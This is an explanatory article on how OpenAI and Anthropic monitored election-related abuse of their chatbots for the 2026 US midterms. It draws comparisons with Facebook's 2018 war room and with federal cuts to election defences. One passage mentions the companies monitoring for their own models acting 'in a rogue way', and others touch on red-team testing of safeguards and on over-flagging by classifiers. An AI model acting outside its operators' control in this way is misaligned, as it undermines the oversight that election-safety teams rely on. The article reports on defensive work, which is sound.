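# The election war rooms of OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2026 US midterms

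## Election war rooms from Facebook in 2018 to the 2024 vote

In the days before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the artificial intelligence (AI) companies OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each set up a team to watch for election-related abuse of its products. The press called both teams war rooms. OpenAI's team, the Election Operations Center, was to run until officials had counted every vote, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), which drew on earlier reporting by Politico. Neither company had had a war room before, as 陈 (2026) reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息* for the Shanghai news site The Paper. The idea came from Facebook in 2018. On election night, Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called it "an old playbook" that had returned "for the deepfake era".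 Deepfakes are images, videos or audio clips made or altered with AI to pass for real recordings.

The midterms decided which party would control the House and the Senate for the last two years of President Trump's term. AI companies also had a stake in the result. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expected the companies to face harsher treatment from Washington after the vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Congressman Greg Casar had threatened that Democrats would haul AI chief executives before Congress if the party won the House.

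An election war room is a temporary team that brings together a company's investigators, policy staff and engineers around a vote so that they can spot abuse and act on it quickly. It draws on the company's year-round trust and safety work, in which staff and automated systems write, apply and enforce rules against harmful use of its products. Policy staff draft the rules. Engineers build classifiers, automated systems that score messages or accounts for signs of a rule violation and flag some for action or human review. Other staff decide whether an account deserves an enforcement action, meaning a warning, a restriction or a ban. A war room gives these people no extra powers, but it lets them act faster because the person who notices a false polling date sits a few feet from the person who can rule on it and the person who can take it down.

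### Facebook's war room of 2018

Russian-linked groups spread false news on Facebook during the 2016 presidential campaign, and the company was slow to take the matter seriously. Days after the vote, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the idea that made-up stories had influenced the outcome "pretty crazy", according to WHYY's *Facebook’s election ‘war room’ takes aim at fake information* (2018), an Associated Press report. Facebook later admitted running thousands of ads that Russian agents had placed to promote false information. Members of Congress attacked the company for failing to stop them, and data privacy scandals in the spring of 2018 intensified calls for regulation, according to Vanian's *Facebook Hopes Election ‘War Room’ Can Repel a Flood of Election Interference* (2018). By then Zuckerberg had made fixing Facebook his personal challenge for the year.

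The war room opened that September at the company's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, in time for Brazil's presidential election in October and the US midterms on 6 November. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran Facebook's election work, wrote in *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time* (2018) that it had over two dozen staff from threat intelligence, data science, software engineering, research, community operations and legal. (Threat intelligence investigators trace coordinated abuse across accounts and link it to the people or groups behind it.) Vanian, who toured the room on 17 October, reported about 20 employees. They were among more than 20,000 people, most of them contractors, who worked on fake accounts, false news and other abuse across Facebook's services. Cheddar reported that the teams worked in the room 24 hours a day in the last days before the midterms.

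Staff watched constantly updated charts on large screens for attempts to keep people from voting, rises in spam, possible foreign interference and user reports of content that broke the rules. Facebook had written software that flagged posts as they began to spread widely, so that someone in the room could review them. Other software followed trends on Twitter and Reddit, in case a campaign there was about to spread to Facebook, and the team also monitored the news. Before the elections, the staff had rehearsed threats ranging from harassment to voter suppression and decided how they would respond.

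Facebook's war room had its first real test during the first round of voting in Brazil, when its systems detected a post falsely claiming that protests had moved Election Day from 7 October to 8 October. This was demobilization, which means discouraging or preventing people from voting, for example with false dates or invented dangers at polling places. The team decided that the post broke Facebook's rules, removed it in under an hour and removed other versions within two hours. After the first results came in, the systems detected a jump in hate speech, and the team found posts that seemed designed to stir up violence against people from the country's Northeast. Moderators removed those posts within two hours of the alert.

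It is hard to judge how much the room contributed to this, because nearly all the evidence came from Facebook. Chakrabarti gave slightly different accounts of the Brazilian case. He wrote in the company's post that the false date had begun to go viral, but told Vanian that the team had removed it "before it had a chance to go viral at all". Brazil's electoral court complained about the amount of misinformation on Facebook and its messaging service WhatsApp, and ordered Facebook to remove more than thirty links to fake reports smearing a politician. Chakrabarti also conceded that "bugs" had stopped the company from taking some steps against manipulation in the first round, but would not say which ones.

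Reporters could not check the room's work for themselves, because Facebook let them in only briefly, kept them from examining employees' screens and asked them not to mention some of the equipment. Molly McKew, a researcher on information warfare, told the Associated Press that outsiders could not tell whether the room helped or was only a "temporary conference room with a bunch of computer monitors in it". Angelo Carusone of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors misinformation, thought Facebook was mostly trying to avoid another public relations disaster. Vanian pointed out that teams in Facebook offices around the world did much of the work remotely, and that the room in Menlo Park was the part a photographer could visit.

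Facebook defended the room by saying that people decide faster face to face. That is plausible when rumours can spread faster than staff can respond by email, but Facebook published no comparison with its earlier remote work. Katie Harbath, who directed its global politics and government outreach, told Vanian that the company would review the room after the midterms, while the Associated Press understood her to mean that it would probably become permanent. She called the effort "our new normal". Four years later, technology companies began the deep cuts to such teams that preceded the 2026 vote.

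### What a chatbot company can see

In 2018, Facebook could see which account had posted the false date for Brazil's election, how fast the post was spreading and who was copying it, and it could delete the copies once the team decided to. OpenAI and Anthropic can see content when a user makes it, but they can't follow it once it leaves their products.

If someone asks a chatbot for two hundred comments about a Senate race, each in the voice of a different invented voter, the company that runs the chatbot can see that one person requested them all. It also has the reply and the account's history, including earlier requests, and its model can refuse before any comments are written. No social network has this advantage. Facebook, for example, sees comments from what look like two hundred people and has to work out that they belong together.

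Once the user has copied the comments into another window, though, the company cannot tell whether they were posted on Facebook, in a private WhatsApp group or nowhere at all, or whether anybody read them. It also cannot take them down. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most people come across AI content on social media and messaging platforms. In it, OpenAI offers to help social media companies use provenance markers when they decide which civic content to recommend. These markers are signals attached to or hidden in a file that show how it was made.

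OpenAI also cannot see what people make with other tools. Someone whom ChatGPT turns away can try a competitor's model, or download one to run on a private computer, where no company can log their use or ban them. In October 2024, OpenAI published a report on influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion or a political outcome by deception. The AI-related case that had spread most widely on social media was a hoax, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes*. A post seemed to show that Russian trolls had been using OpenAI's model and had forgotten to pay for it. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said that the company's models had not generated the post. OpenAI could rule itself out by checking its own records, but those records could not show who had written the post or what tool they had used.

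Anthropic drew a more comforting conclusion from the same difference in *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). The company argued that chatbots carry a lower risk of amplification than social media because they mostly deal with one person at a time, while a social network's algorithms decide what millions see. This describes Claude accurately, but a user can still post Claude's text on a service that spreads it widely, so the argument is about where the damage would appear.

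A chatbot can produce a false polling date by itself, in a private conversation where nobody else is present to object. This hazard had no close counterpart in Facebook's war room, because false dates on a social network come from users. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) reported that the company's model was prone to hallucinations, or confident statements that are wrong, and was not trained often enough to keep up with particular elections. A chatbot company therefore has to watch its own product as well as its users. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, listed both jobs for OpenAI's team: stopping people from breaking the company's terms and stopping the models themselves from acting "in a rogue way".

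### What the companies tried in 2024

Many people had expected 2024 to be the first AI election. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts feared a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud that year, and US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations already experimenting with AI. When the industry announced its response, OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) cited two earlier cases. In September 2023, an audio clip circulated in Slovakia in which a leading candidate appeared to claim that he would rig the vote. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in the state's primary.

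That response was *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, which technology companies presented on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political, military and intelligence leaders. Twenty companies joined at the launch, and the conference has since listed 27, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X.

The signatories defined "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing audio, video or images made with AI that either faked what a candidate, an election official or another key figure had said or done, or gave voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The definition left out text, so it would not have covered the two hundred invented voters or anything from Claude, which could only produce text that year. The accord also exempted models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

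Under the accord, the companies agreed to seven goals, from prevention to public awareness, and eight steps to pursue "through 2024". They would develop ways to mark and detect AI content, assess their models for risk, look for deceptive content on their own platforms and deal with it, share what they learned, tell the public what they were doing, work with outside experts and support public education. The provisions on marking and sharing matter most for overcoming each company's limited view. If OpenAI attaches a marker to an image and TikTok's systems read it, each company learns something it could not have found out alone. The accord named two marking methods. C2PA is a standard for signed metadata that travels with a file, and SynthID is a watermark hidden in the content itself.

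Most of the promises were noncommittal. Companies would be "seeking to detect" content and "working toward" attaching markers, and they stated that no combination of methods could remove the risk. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and pointed out that the accord contained no way to measure progress. The criticism holds up, since a company could have met the commitment to transparency by publishing its policies, and the steps expired at the end of the year. But the accord did get most of the large makers and distributors of AI content to agree on one definition, which critics could hold them to.

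OpenAI (2024) had published its own plan a month before the accord and kept updating it until after the US vote. The company banned using its tools to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments, and applications that discouraged people from voting. It set its image generator, DALL·E, to refuse requests for images of real people, including politicians. ChatGPT directed Americans who asked how or where to vote to CanIVote.org, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

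Three days after the election, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had rejected an estimated 250,000-plus requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz in the month before the vote. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed people to CanIVote.org in about a million responses that month. On Election Day and the day after, ChatGPT referred people who asked about results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters in about two million responses.

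The 250,000 figure counts requests, so a person who tried five wordings of the same joke added five to it. OpenAI did not estimate how many of the requests had a deceptive purpose, or how many images of politicians got past the filter. The figure shows that demand was high and refusals were frequent. Whether the refusals prevented any harm depends on what users did after being refused, which OpenAI could not see.

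Anthropic went further than OpenAI's ban on building campaign applications and barred all political campaigning with Claude. Its automated systems looked for misinformation and influence operations. The company usually gave a warning for a first violation, and a human reviewed the case before it suspended anyone. Staff and outside policy experts ran more than a dozen rounds of tests trying to get Claude to break the rules, and during the US election period they tested its responses to misinformation every day. Americans who asked about voting saw a pop-up with a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organization Democracy Works.

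Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings and bans for repeat offenders. Most violations concerned campaigning. Election topics made up less than half a percent of Claude's use for most of the year and a little over 1 percent in the weeks before the US vote. Anthropic analysed this use with Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without exposing individual chats, and found that in about two-thirds of election conversations in the week of the vote, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. The number of enforcement actions is small for a product used worldwide. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that abuse was rare, but also with its systems having missed most of the abuse, and the company gave no estimate of how much they missed.

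The one surprise Anthropic described was a gap in Claude's knowledge, not abuse. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give the correct dates because its training data ended in April. Anthropic then made that limit clearer to users and added it to the model's standing instructions.

OpenAI's January 2024 plan for elections describes a "cross-functional effort" that joined its safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams so that they could investigate abuse quickly. These teams are close to those on Chakrabarti's list from 2018. OpenAI repeated the description word for word in slides from May 2024, which are on the website of the California Senate's elections committee. On 31 October it added that its teams were testing the safeguards and monitoring for attempts to evade them. The company did not mention a room, a named centre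 or special hours in any of these statements. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said in 2026 that the new centre "builds on that yearslong work". The reports that call the centre a first are therefore probably right that the room is new, but OpenAI already had a similar team in 2024. It may also have run a similar centre that year without announcing it.

### Why AI did less damage in 2024 than many had feared

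The 2024 election saw plenty of misinformation, but AI had less to do with it than expected. *The US election was largely trouble-free, but a flood of misinformation* (Cassidy and Klepper, 2024) reported that bomb threats in five battleground states were the most serious test for officials on election day, and that misinformation meant to undermine trust in the vote was everywhere. Poynter (2024) found that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the final weeks, which were about pet-eating and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. People who want to believe a rumour do not need video of it, which may be the best available explanation for AI's limited role and does not depend on anything the AI companies did.

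Nimmo said the foreign operators whom OpenAI caught used its models for an intermediate step, such as making a picture for a post that people had planned and would distribute themselves. He said they were experimenting, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that AI was winning them larger audiences. After the vote, the company reported that no US election-related influence operation had gone viral or built a lasting following through its models. AI had made content cheaper to produce, but these operators already had enough content and lacked readers. The finding covers only the operations that OpenAI discovered among its own users, so it leaves out anyone who avoided notice or used a different model.

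Frazier (2025), writing for the legal and security publication Lawfare, gave more credit to the defences, arguing that AI companies and public policy had both helped to protect the 2024 elections. The best evidence that policy helped is the case of the fake Biden call. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick. Penalties on that scale may well have deterred imitators, but one prosecution and a lack of copies do not prove that they did.

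The simplest explanation is that voters in 2024 were protected partly because some AI products did not exist yet or were available only to researchers. In May 2024 OpenAI had not yet released Sora, its video generator, to the public. ChatGPT users could choose only from preset voices, so they could not use it to copy a politician's. DALL·E rejected requests for images of candidates, and Claude could not generate images or speech.

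AI did cause one problem that refusing requests could not have prevented, because politicians could dismiss evidence as AI-made once the public knew that deepfakes existed. After CNN reported that Mark Robinson, North Carolina's lieutenant governor, had made offensive comments on a pornography forum, Robinson claimed that the evidence was AI-made. An expert told a local television station that faking it with AI would be "nearly impossible".

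Some of these explanations still hold. A false story still needs an audience, and rumours that work without AI will go on working. But most of the tools' limits had gone by the summer before the midterms. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, observed that people could hardly tell AI images from real ones and that machine-written text had become much less stiff. He also expected that agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make deceptive campaigns far cheaper to run, and he noted fears of cyberattacks on campaigns and voting systems. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had written to technology companies with a list of measures he wanted them to take against deceptive election content.

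## Cuts to trust and safety teams and federal election defences, 2022 to 2026

AI tools were more capable in 2026 than in 2024, but fewer people were looking for election abuse. Social networks began cutting staff and loosening their rules in late 2022. In 2025, the second Trump administration closed or shrank federal offices that tracked foreign influence and helped states protect their voting systems. Election security experts warned before the midterms that these changes had left the country more exposed.

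### Layoffs and rule changes at the social networks

The deepest cuts came at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. On 4 November, four days before the midterms, the company dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, said that trust and safety had lost only about 15 percent of its staff and that most front-line moderators had kept their jobs. He resigned within a week, and the cuts continued. According to figures that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to obtain from the company, X's trust and safety staff worldwide fell 30 percent between Musk's purchase and the end of May 2023, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of engineers who worked on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55.

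Losing the engineers probably did more harm than losing the same number of moderators would have, because moderators mostly review what classifiers flag, and engineers have to retrain the classifiers when spammers change their wording. In September 2023, after the press reported that X had cut about half of its election integrity team, Musk wrote that the team had been "undermining election integrity" and that its members were gone.

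Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced 11,000 layoffs the day after the 2022 midterms and another 10,000 the following March. Google's parent, Alphabet, announced 12,000 in January 2023. Neither company published the share that came from trust and safety, so these totals are a poor measure of how much election work was lost. Reporters learned of some specific cuts, including at least a third of the staff at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against disinformation and harassment.

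In June 2023, Google's YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organizations rated suspect posts. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, which users write. Meta's automated systems would still search for illegal content and serious violations, but the company would wait for a user to complain before acting on lesser ones.

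Some outside monitoring of elections also ended. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, had worked with partners in 2020 and 2022 to trace election rumours and report some of them to the platforms. It faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, lost most of its staff in 2024 and stopped its election work.

None of these cuts took place at an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly over the same years, and there is no sign that either made comparable cuts to the staff who enforce its rules. OpenAI did break up its Superalignment team in May 2024, but that team researched how to control future AI systems and did not police accounts. The cuts at social networks affected the AI companies indirectly, because by 2026 several of the largest places to post a fake AI video had fewer staff or looser rules than in 2022, and a war room at OpenAI could not make up for that.

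On 20 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democratic lawmakers who oversee intelligence and elections wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. The record of layoffs and relaxed rules supports the charge of backsliding against X and Meta, but the same charge against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to rest on the quality of their safeguards.

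### What the federal government cut

The administration cut defences against both foreign influence on elections and foreign interference in the voting. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 7 October 2026, distinguishes the two. Foreign governments can try to influence what voters believe or how candidates behave, for instance with covert propaganda. They can also interfere with the voting itself, for instance by hacking a voter database or calling in bomb threats to polling places.

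The main federal defence against interference was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It offered free help to state and local officials and to the companies that supply voting equipment. A separate body, the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, supplied security tools and checklists for responding to an attack, according to the R Street Institute's *The AI Election, From the Front Pages to the Ballot Box*. In early 2025 the department placed on leave CISA employees who worked with election officials, and stopped funding the centre. CISA lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 staff that year.

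During those months, political appointees at Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the findings so that they could pass them to the White House. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, attributes this account to two former administration officials. CISA's staff said they could not do it, partly because Musk's cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency, had just laid off the people with the necessary skills. The request also alarmed the staff. One of the former officials thought the White House might keep the findings in reserve to "invalidate" results it disliked.

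In July 2026, Raw Story's *'Keeps me up at night'* (2026) reported that state election officials complained of losing federal cybersecurity support they used to rely on. The same month, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Tobias Read, Oregon's Democratic secretary of state, said CISA and similar agencies had largely gone quiet. Iranian hackers had defaced Arizona's online portal for candidate biographies in 2025. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, also a Democrat, told Johnson that his office had no formal relationship with CISA. The office had built a "loose and often informal network" with other states, police and intelligence agencies, which Fontes considered much weaker than a committed federal agency would be.

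On 10 July 2026 the White House fired two Democratic members of the Election Assistance Commission, Ben Hovland and Thomas Hicks. The commission oversees testing and security standards for voting machines. A Republican member, Christy McCormick, had reportedly resigned. Hovland told NPR that removing such safeguards strained the system and would probably reduce public confidence in elections.

For an AI company, though, the offices that dealt with foreign influence mattered more, because they knew things about hostile operators that no company could learn from its own records. After Russia's efforts to influence the 2016 election, the first Trump administration created an FBI task force that investigated foreign deception and shared its findings with state and local officials and social media companies. Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered it closed in February 2025. That April, the State Department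 closed its office for countering foreign propaganda, which had succeeded the Global Engagement Center and worked abroad.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, kept part of its work on foreign influence. Its Foreign Malign Influence Center had uncovered operations in earlier elections, including one that Iran backed against Trump. In August 2025 the office announced that it would scale back the center. It has since moved many of the center's duties to other offices, which the Brennan Center says has fragmented the work. This hurts companies as well as spy agencies, because an investigator with an urgent question needs to know whom to call.

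By October the complaints reached beyond the states. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, published on 14 October by the government technology site Nextgov, DiMolfetta (2026) described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry. His sources said this was happening just as AI gave foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages. The defence news site Defense One carried the story as *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, and its summary included the partners' complaint that both states and companies were getting less help.

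The Washington Post reported that the cuts had complicated efforts to counter schemes by Russia and other adversaries, according to Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026). Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote", as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CNN had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts. They thought the intelligence agencies were still tracking efforts by Russia, China and Iran, but that the cuts had made it harder for the agencies to pass on what they found.

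In a primetime address in July, Trump warned about foreign attacks on election infrastructure. He alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election but, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots.

### Why a temporary team might not be enough

Several of the people who raised the alarm had run the defences that were now weaker. Drudge Retort's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes Geoff Hale, a former CISA official, calling election security a "fractured shield". Jessica Brandt, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 election. Tim Harper leads work on elections and democracy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. He appears in Kiowa County Press' *Midterm elections will likely see increased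 effects of misinformation*, which reported that experts expected federal security activity to fall. Their concerns centred on the loss of federal support and on foreign influence, so they apply only indirectly to the war rooms.

A war room lets existing staff decide faster but adds little to what they know. Suppose a foreign operator opens fifty accounts in April and asks only harmless questions until October. An investigator who has followed the operator since spring may recognize its habits, while a colleague who joins the election team for the last week would see fifty ordinary customers. Facebook's 2018 war room also depended on software and staff that the company kept all year. If a company cuts those permanent resources, a temporary team has less to act on. This is a reasonable inference from how investigations work, but no company has published a test of it, such as a comparison of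 detection rates before and after layoffs.

There is better evidence that companies depend on outside warnings. On the eve of the 2018 midterms, US law enforcement told Facebook about accounts that might have foreign links, and the company blocked about 30 accounts on Facebook and 85 on Instagram. In 2020 an FBI tip led Facebook to a small network centred on a fake news site and run by people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. In August 2024 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write about the US presidential race, and said its investigation had benefited from information Microsoft had published about the operation a week earlier.

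Such tips help because each organisation may see only part of an operation. An operator might write posts with Claude, make pictures with another company's model and publish both on X. Anthropic would see requests for what looked like ordinary marketing copy, and X would see a few new accounts with similar opinions. An intelligence agency might know who was paying for the work. Each could overlook its own piece or judge it too weak to act on, but if the agency shared the payment record, Anthropic and X would know where to look.

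There is also good evidence that the federal channels had weakened, since officials, companies and former insiders described the same problem to different newsrooms. But this evidence is testimony, and many of the people who gave it had lost jobs, funding or services in the cuts. Counts of the warnings that agencies sent to companies in 2024 and 2026 would be much stronger evidence, but none are public. It is also unclear how much contact AI companies had with the agencies before the cuts. The Brennan Center describes the FBI task force as sharing information with social media companies, and most of the task force's history predates ChatGPT.

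The least certain part of the argument is whether these cuts made a successful influence operation more likely in 2026. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, too many things affect how people vote for anyone to isolate the effect of one operation, so federal investigations have concentrated on how common the campaigns are and how they work. The experts could show that there were fewer people to catch an operation and fewer ways to pass on a warning, but not how many more votes an operator might change as a result.

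### The companies' answer

The companies had a good reply to the charge that their teams were temporary. OpenAI presented its new centre as an extension of its earlier election work. If most of the centre's staff did the same job in July, most of the worry about lost experience doesn't apply to them. It would still apply to the social networks, where many experienced staff had left.

In late 2023, after its layoffs, Meta said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, about twice the figure that Facebook gave in 2018. But that total covers everything from fraud to child safety, and Meta gave it before changing its rules in January 2025. Even a large workforce can do less about election falsehoods if the company asks it to look for fewer of them.

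Companies also pointed to automation. Google's Susan Jasper said at the start of 2024 that early experiments suggested AI would speed up the company's response to new threats, according to The Washington Times (2024). When TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025, it said that automated systems found and took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. This is plausible for spam and for copies of known material. But the figure counts only content that was removed, so a system could reach 85 percent and still miss most deceptive posts. A classifier also cannot supply the kind of tip that Facebook got in 2018, which came from activity the company could not see.

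Companies can also warn each other without help from Washington. Microsoft's report helped OpenAI in 2024, and *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) used threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to show how foreign adversaries were changing their tactics. These reports replace part of what the federal offices used to provide. But companies choose when to publish them, and a company cannot intercept a foreign agency's messages or trace its payments as a government can.

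### The case that the old system was censorship

Many conservatives saw the cuts as correcting an abuse. They argued that officials had used warnings about disinformation to get platforms to suppress Americans' lawful speech. Bondi made a version of this argument when she closed the FBI task force, saying she wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization". Secretary of State Marco Rubio likewise accused his department's office of helping to silence Americans.

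Their best example dates from before the 2020 election, when the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. When the New York Post published a true story based on emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, Facebook reduced its spread while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that the company should not have demoted it. He also said that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes. Meta made a related argument for its new rules in January 2025, when it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. The old arrangement therefore had drawbacks that its defenders should take into account.

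Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration over its contacts with social media platforms, and in July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from such contact. In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out that order by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure was likely to harm them in future, and noted that the platforms had often had their own reasons for removing posts. It did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment.

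Much of the disagreement is about whether the government can warn companies about foreign operators without also steering what Americans may say. The two activities differ in principle, since the 2018 tip concerned who was behind a set of accounts and the complaints about COVID-19 concerned what people were saying. In 2020 CISA did something closer to the second when it forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to the platforms, but it had stopped by the 2022 midterms. This suggests an administration could end the contested work and keep the rest. But the laptop story began with a warning about foreigners and ended with less reach for an American newspaper, so limiting the government to such warnings would not entirely remove the risk to Americans' speech.

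By 2026, the voting officials whom the federal offices were meant to help had also come to distrust them. They feared that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) might try to undermine results that Trump disliked, according to *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Miles Parks, NPR, 2026). Several secretaries of state told Johnson that the federal government was the greatest threat to elections in their states, ahead of any foreign country or AI. In the same month, the Justice Department had threatened to prosecute officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. More money for CISA could bring back its specialists, but officials who fear DHS would still hesitate to share their weaknesses with it.

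## The safeguards both companies built, March to October 2026

On 16 March 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to 17 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about deepfakes and the coming midterms. The week before, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate, according to *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In the letter, Warner (2026) argued that voluntary measures and a patchwork of state laws were nearly the only defences against fake media, and that an "abrupt pullback in federal resources" had made a joint effort necessary.

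Warner asked the makers of AI tools to take six steps. He wanted them to attach provenance markers, including prominent visible watermarks, to any media their products create, and to require the same of companies that resell those products. He asked them to share their detection methods with social networks, competitors and trusted newsrooms, and to run rapid-response channels where journalists and civil society groups could check a suspect clip. He also wanted them to give victims of impersonation a way to report it, and to look for impersonation campaigns themselves and warn the victims promptly. His separate list of ten measures for social networks included screening uploads for markers and keeping a public database of fakes that broke their rules.

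The letter had no legal force and set no deadline. Most of the list also had little bearing on Anthropic, whose models make no images, video or audio. Warner did not ask what a chatbot would tell a voter who wanted to know where to vote, but others soon raised similar concerns. On 13 May two congressmen, one from each party, asked seven companies how they handled political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources, according to *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), from Rep. Mike Lawler's office. In June, civil society groups warned in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) that changes in election law and redrawn districts had left many voters confused about where and how to cast a ballot.

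Anthropic published its plan on 24 April and OpenAI followed in May. Anthropic updated its plan on 14 October and OpenAI updated its own on 20 October. OpenAI's partnership with the Associated Press was new, but other parts of its May plan repackaged earlier announcements, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* pointed out.

### Campaign content under the two sets of rules

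OpenAI bans election interference, efforts to discourage people from voting, and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. Anthropic's rules, listed in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), prohibit deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political debate, voter fraud, interference with voting systems, and misleading information about how to vote.

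The companies have different rules on honest campaigning. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether or not the message is true, and in October it specified that the ban covers images and video. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administrative work. Anthropic had barred all campaigning with Claude in 2024, but in 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. By April 2026, its tests of Claude included "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests the model should fulfil.

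Suppose a state senate candidate wants a chatbot to write an accurate email about her record on school funding, asking 80,000 voters for their support. This is almost certainly scaled campaign messaging under OpenAI's rule, so ChatGPT should not write it. Anthropic's testers would probably mark a refusal by Claude as a mistake. If she asked for the same appeal in the voices of 500 invented parents, she would break both companies' rules.

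Under OpenAI's rule, staff do not have to decide whether a claim about school funding is true. But the company's plan gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", and the text of an email written by ChatGPT does not show whether the candidate will send it to 80 people or 80,000. Reviewers have to infer the scale from clues such as one account requesting hundreds of variants. Anthropic's rule does not restrict honest campaigns, which matters most to small ones that cannot pay a copywriter. But classifiers and reviewers have to recognize deception, often about local matters they have no information on, and they cannot tell from the text of a volunteer's testimonial whether the volunteer exists.

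In June, Bernard noticed that OpenAI's formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning, while its election plan allowed campaigns a fair range of tasks. A cautious campaign lawyer who read only the policy would have told staff not to use ChatGPT at all.

The company also refused to run political ads during the 2026 cycle, and it linked the refusal to its rule against scaled advocacy. It had begun showing ads in some of its consumer products earlier in the year.

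### Classifiers and investigators

A usage rule has little effect unless the company detects violations. Classifiers do most of this detection, and the company sets the score at which its systems block a reply or send the conversation to a person. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more students writing essays about voter fraud.

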